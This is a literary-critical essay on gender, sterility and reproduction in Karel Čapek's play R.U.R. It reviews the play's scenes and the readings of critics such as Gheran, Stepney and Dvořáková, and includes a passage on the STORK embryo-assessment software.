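Rossum's robots replace babies as well as workers. Women used to give birth to every new worker, but now a company run by six men makes fifteen thousand robots a day. Some critics therefore start by asking who makes life in the play and what happens to the women who used to do it.

Fabry, the technical director, defends this way of making workers to Human Helena. After begging her pardon, he tells her that "to give birth to a machine is wonderful progress" because it is quicker and more convenient. Helena also talks about robots as if they had mothers. When the typist Sulla says she comes from the factory, Helena replies, "Oh, you were born here," and Sulla answers that she was made there.

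The factory makes robots male and female only to suit its customers, but people also use different words for them. In the Czech cast list of Project Gutenberg's *Rossum´s Universal Robots*, Marius is a *Robot* and Sulla a *Robotka*, the feminine form. The managers chose the two names because they thought Marius and Sulla were lovers, although the robots themselves could never be a couple. Helena tells Domin that Marius and Sulla were Roman generals who fought each other.

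Domin complains that there are no women on the island and that the men talk about nothing but production, as if they were under a curse. Shmoop's unsigned study guide *RUR Gender Quotes* asks who cursed them and why there are no female scientists.

### The five-minute proposal

The human Helena learns from Domin that male and female robots feel no attraction to each other. She finds this horrible and says she doesn't know whether to loathe the robots or envy them. Domin then asks her to marry him. The other managers have gone to cook breakfast and will be back in five minutes, so he has put his watch on the table.

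Helena refuses to marry Domin. He tells her that she will have to marry one of the other five men, since they have all fallen in love with her. She suggests that he marry a robot, and he replies, "A robot isn't a woman." With a minute left, he puts both hands on her shoulders and says that she must either tell him something repulsive to his face or give in. She calls him a ruffian, and he says that a man is supposed to be one. She tells him he is crushing her. Her last words on the proposal are "Not for anything in the world … but Harry!" The managers come in wearing aprons. When they confirm that everything is finished in the kitchen, Domin says, "Here too."

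Čapek wrote the proposal scene as comedy, and the men's aprons are part of the joke. Robots have no sense of taste, so the men have to cook for themselves even in the most automated place on earth. But Human Helena never accepts Domin's proposal, and he announces the engagement as if it were routine business.

In *Masculinity in Dystopian Science Fiction* (SFRA Review), Dağcı takes the scene and Domin's earlier behaviour as examples of traditional masculinity. Domin keeps hold of Helena's hand, asks her to lift her veil and guesses her age. He also makes Sulla turn round and invites Helena to feel Sulla's skin. These details belong together because Domin handles a guest and a product in much the same way.

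However, Dağcı mistakes Domin and Human Helena for robots, which spoils the larger argument that men have passed their masculinity on to machines. The robots in the Prologue don't bully or desire anyone, while Domin, a human man, presses Helena to marry him. Act Three offers better evidence for the argument. The robot Damon says that to be like people one must kill and dominate, and he tells Alquist to read the history books, though he blames people in general rather than men.

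### Two Helenas without children

In Act One, the human Helena has a room that the stage directions describe as "purely feminine" and her old nurse, Nana, but no child for Nana to look after. When Nana remarks that God knows why, Helena bends down to her mirror and asks, "Why not me?" and how she could have helped it. She seems to assume that the failure is hers, and never considers that it might be Domin's. Nobody else in the play considers male infertility either.

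The flowers in Human Helena's room add to her distress. Hallemeier has named a new cyclamen after her, *Cyclamen Helenae*, and Domin tells her it is as beautiful as she is. Hallemeier makes his flowers grow unnaturally fast, and boasts that he will soon have a whole new "Garden of Paradise". After Alquist compares the human race to a dead flower, Helena asks the flowers what they would bloom for if they were sterile. Gall then tells her that they are, which means the men have honoured a childless woman with a flower that cannot set seed. She pulls off some petals, asks the flowers what she should do, and runs to fetch Rossum's manuscript. In Act Two she tries to tell Domin that she had been horrified by "making people like sterile flowers".

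Between those two moments with the flowers, Human Helena asks Gall about Robot Helena. He says he wanted to make the robot like her but failed, and that the robot walks about in a daze and is good for nothing. Then he speaks to the robot as if she were in the room, telling her that she will never be anyone's lover or mother and will never see her own beauty in her children's faces. Human Helena covers her face and begs him to stop, but he goes on to imagine Robot Helena coming to life for a moment, screaming with horror and throwing stones into the machines that "give birth to robots and destroy women's ability to be women". "Poor Helena!" he says, and Human Helena repeats it.

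Most of this applies equally to Helena, who is listening. Gall doesn't seem to notice, though he has known her for ten years. He also describes almost exactly what she does a few minutes later, when she attacks the factory herself, with fire instead of stones. She may have got the idea more from Gall's daydream than from anything she was told about the causes of the sterility.

Audiences at the Prague premiere could hardly have missed the likeness between the two Helenas, since Eva Vrchlická played both, according to the cast list in Horáková. She would have looked into a mirror in both roles. In Act Three, Robot Helena studies herself in Alquist's mirror and asks what beauty is for. Then she sees the robot Primus in it and calls him over to stand next to her.

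Česká knižnice compares Gall with Pygmalion, the sculptor of Greek myth who fell in love with his statue and married her after Aphrodite brought her to life. In this reading, Gall started altering the robots because he loved Human Helena. In Wyllie's translation, Domin gives that reason, while Gall insists that he did it for himself, as an experiment. Gall may only be protecting Helena, who has just told the others that she begged him for years to do it. Whatever his motive, he is less fortunate than Pygmalion, because Robot Helena wakes after his death and loves somebody else.

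### What the men keep from her

The managers are devoted to Human Helena but tell her nothing about the danger they are in. On the morning of the siege they quietly bring in flowers while Hallemeier whispers that she "who sleeps knows nothing". Domin gives her a gunboat for the anniversary of her arrival and calls it a good solid boat. When she reaches into his pocket for another present, she pulls out a revolver. Once the danger seems to have passed, she asks why nobody warned her, and Domin replies, "Matters like this are not for you." Helena, who is thirty-one, has already burned the manuscript when the managers vote in Act Two on whether to sell it to the robots. She asks whether she has a say, and Domin tells her that this isn't something for a girl like her.

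The men's secrecy helps to destroy them, because Human Helena burns the manuscript without knowing that they were counting on it to save their lives. She repeatedly asks why they had not told her. Čapek puts the burning and the revelation only minutes apart, so it is hard to believe that he meant the audience to admire the men's protectiveness. But Human Helena also kept a secret, letting Gall alter robots for three years without telling her husband.

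### Frankenstein's island

Gheran's *Relating Romantic Monsters to Dystopian Robots* offers the fullest reading of the sterility in terms of gender. Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818) is also about a man who makes a living creature without a woman, and Gheran follows the critic Anne Mellor in seeing this as an attempt to take the power of reproduction away from women and nature. Gheran also draws on Susan Griffin's *Woman and Nature*, which describes an old Western habit of associating men with reason and science, and women with nature and unreason, and of expecting the first to control the second.

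For Gheran, Rossum's island is Frankenstein's laboratory on a larger scale, where the punishment falls on the whole species instead of one scientist. Human Helena comes from outside and threatens the island's order, as visitors often do in stories about utopian islands. The men keep her in her feminine room and ignore her objections. Young Rossum also designs happiness and playfulness out of the robots, which Gheran considers another way of repressing the feminine. Nature responds by stopping human births, and the robots, built for efficiency, get rid of inefficient human beings.

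This reading explains details that the obsolescence readings leave out, such as why a woman burns the manuscript and why she does it in that room. Gall's words about an offence against nature also support it. But if nature is taking revenge on men for shutting women out, it is strange that human Helena, who wanted a child and had nothing to do with inventing robots, suffers from the sterility more visibly than any of the managers.

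Gheran also calls Human Helena the only female human character, which leaves out Nana, the play's most stubborn defender of natural reproduction. It is not clear that happiness and playfulness are feminine in this play, since Hallemeier loves music and flowers and Fabry makes up verses to a lamp. A critic who says that young Rossum removed the feminine when he removed the violin has to accept the association that Griffin was criticizing.

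Gheran doesn't think Čapek opposed artificial life as such, and takes the play's lesson to be that people who make life should imitate nature, as Gall does when he makes his robots more human, rather than try to improve on it. But old Rossum had already tried imitation, and his man lived for three days. Gall's altered robots include Radius, who leads the massacre, as well as Primus and Robot Helena, so being closer to nature did not make them safe.

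In Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein*, the scientist destroys the half-finished mate he had promised his creature, partly because he fears that the two would have children. Domin sells female robots by the thousand without this fear, because they cannot reproduce.

### Foolish women

Critics who look at the women as characters tend to be less forgiving. In *R.U.R. and the test of time*, the computer scientist Stepney describes Human Helena as a foolish young woman whose job is to listen to explanations and make rash decisions, and Nana as a foolish old woman who rants for comic effect. Stepney wrote the piece for the Czech centenary volume that Alena Dvořáková discusses in her Dublin Review of Books essay. Dvořáková notes that the women who contributed to the volume, especially the scientists, had some fun with the play's female characters. She considers these characters embodiments of unreason,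 naivety and superstition, and thinks they are the one part of the play that is "perhaps beyond rescue".

The human Helena calls herself a stupid girl and a silly girl within a few pages of the Prologue, and in Act Two she agrees with Domin that asking for the robots to have souls was very stupid of her. The men look almost as foolish. All six want to marry a woman they have known for less than an hour, and Hallemeier declares the crisis over because a boat has arrived on time. Horáková treats the play's characters as types and cites a comparison with the figures in medieval morality plays, who stand for a social position or a moral quality. None of the characters has much inner life, but the men stand for science, industry and commerce, while the women stand for feeling and faith.

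Stepney also asks why Nana isn't a robot. If robots were meant to end drudgery, the island where they are made should have been the first place to do without a maid. Čapek probably needed Nana for her religious opinions, but she is still an old woman who fetches, tidies and fastens dresses while the managers talk about having freed mankind from labour.

The 2012 amateur production that Stepney watched on video gave many of the men's roles to women and left Domin as the only male character. She found that this casting gave the play a very different feel. It would also weaken Gheran's reading, since women would be running the factory.

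### Robots without sex

In the Dublin Review of Books, Dvořáková makes the more unusual suggestion that the robots can be read as a metaphor for a human-like existence that is biologically asexual and socially queer or gay, though she doubts that Čapek intended it. Asexual fits better than gay, because the ordinary robots are not attracted to anyone. The reading makes sense of Human Helena's odd remark about envy. She makes it just before a man she has barely met starts counting down the minutes to their engagement, a pressure that a robot would never face.

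The later acts are harder to reconcile with a reading of the robots as a queer alternative to the family, because in them the alternative fails. In Act Three the robots still want to multiply without sex. Damon imagines a thousand machines pouring out new robots, but Alquist tells them that if they want to live they will have to breed like animals. The play's only hope of new life then comes from a male and a female robot who fall in love.

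In *Robotické bábätká* ("Robot Babies"), a chapter of Jemelka and Lesňák's *100 let R. U. R* (2020), Odorčák reverses the play's premise and asks whether robots could create human beings. His main example is STORK, a computer program that assesses images of human embryos for fertility clinics. It compares each embryo with many earlier cases and predicts whether the embryo is likely to develop after transfer to the womb. In tests it did better than some human embryologists. When Odorčák wrote, the program only gave advice, and he knew of no pregnancy that had resulted from its recommendation.

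He then imagines software also choosing the sperm and egg. Laboratories could already keep embryos alive until about the thirteenth day, and hospitals could in exceptional cases save babies born at twenty-two weeks. If engineers ever found a way to sustain the embryo through the weeks between, machines could manage the whole process from conception to birth. A friend of Odorčák's who works in computing saw no problem with this, as long as it worked.

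This takeover would differ from the one in the play. Rossum's factory produces adult workers and has no use for children, while Odorčák's machines would produce human babies even if women stopped giving birth. The babies would still need years of care, so the childhood that Fabry wanted to eliminate would remain. Odorčák thinks both Helenas should have a say in judging such babies, whereas Domin and Gall never gave them one.

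### Blaming the men or blaming the women

If the play criticizes men who replace birth with production, it does so best in Gall's attack on the machines and Human Helena's remark about sterile flowers. Fabry comes close to admitting the fault during the siege, when he imagines his farm and says that there they will do "something that we've so far been neglecting", and that Helena can be in charge of them all. Soon afterwards the besieged men make speeches to the electric lamp that shows the generator is still running. They praise it as science, invention and the torch of progress. Human Helena calls it the evening lamp in a family home and tells imaginary children that it is time for sleep, and then the lamp goes out.

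One can also read the play as blaming women. Nana believes God is punishing women's bodies for men's pride, and Alquist ends his attack on idleness by saying that women will not give men children. Such complaints were common at the time. In his 1899 speech "The Strenuous Life", Theodore Roosevelt warned that a nation is close to doom when its men fear work and its women fear motherhood, which is nearly Alquist's argument. In July 1920 France, alarmed by its losses in the First World War, banned propaganda for contraception.

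Czech women were also gaining new rights. They voted in their first parliamentary election in April 1920, the month Čapek finished the play. Zachová finds that the basic theme of all the fiction by Čapek's elder sister, Helena Čapková, is a tension between women's new identity and motherhood. She also quotes Josef's wife, Jarmila Čapková, who remembered the "woman question" as a burning issue for young people of her generation. So Čapek could have met the argument at home. But nobody in the play mentions contraception, abortion or votes for women. And people who worried about population usually wanted particular nations or classes to have more children, whereas in *R.U.R.* births stop everywhere.

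The two readings are less opposed than they look, because Gall's line supports both. He accuses the machines of destroying women's ability to be women, by which he means lovers and mothers, and he does not consider that they might have wanted anything else, such as work in his laboratory. Human Helena's actions go beyond those roles. She arrives to start a revolution among the robots, and she does more than any of the managers to end their production. But she too gives the missing children as her main reason for ending it.

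Alquist tells the robot couple at the end that they will be husband and wife, which can look like a return to the traditional family. Their courtship is better than the human one, in which Domin proposes to Helena Glory with his watch on the table. Robot Helena combs Primus's hair and laughs at him, and he says that they belong to each other. But Alquist sends them off as Adam and Eve without asking Robot Helena whether she wants children. She has mentioned two dogs and their puppies, but never children.
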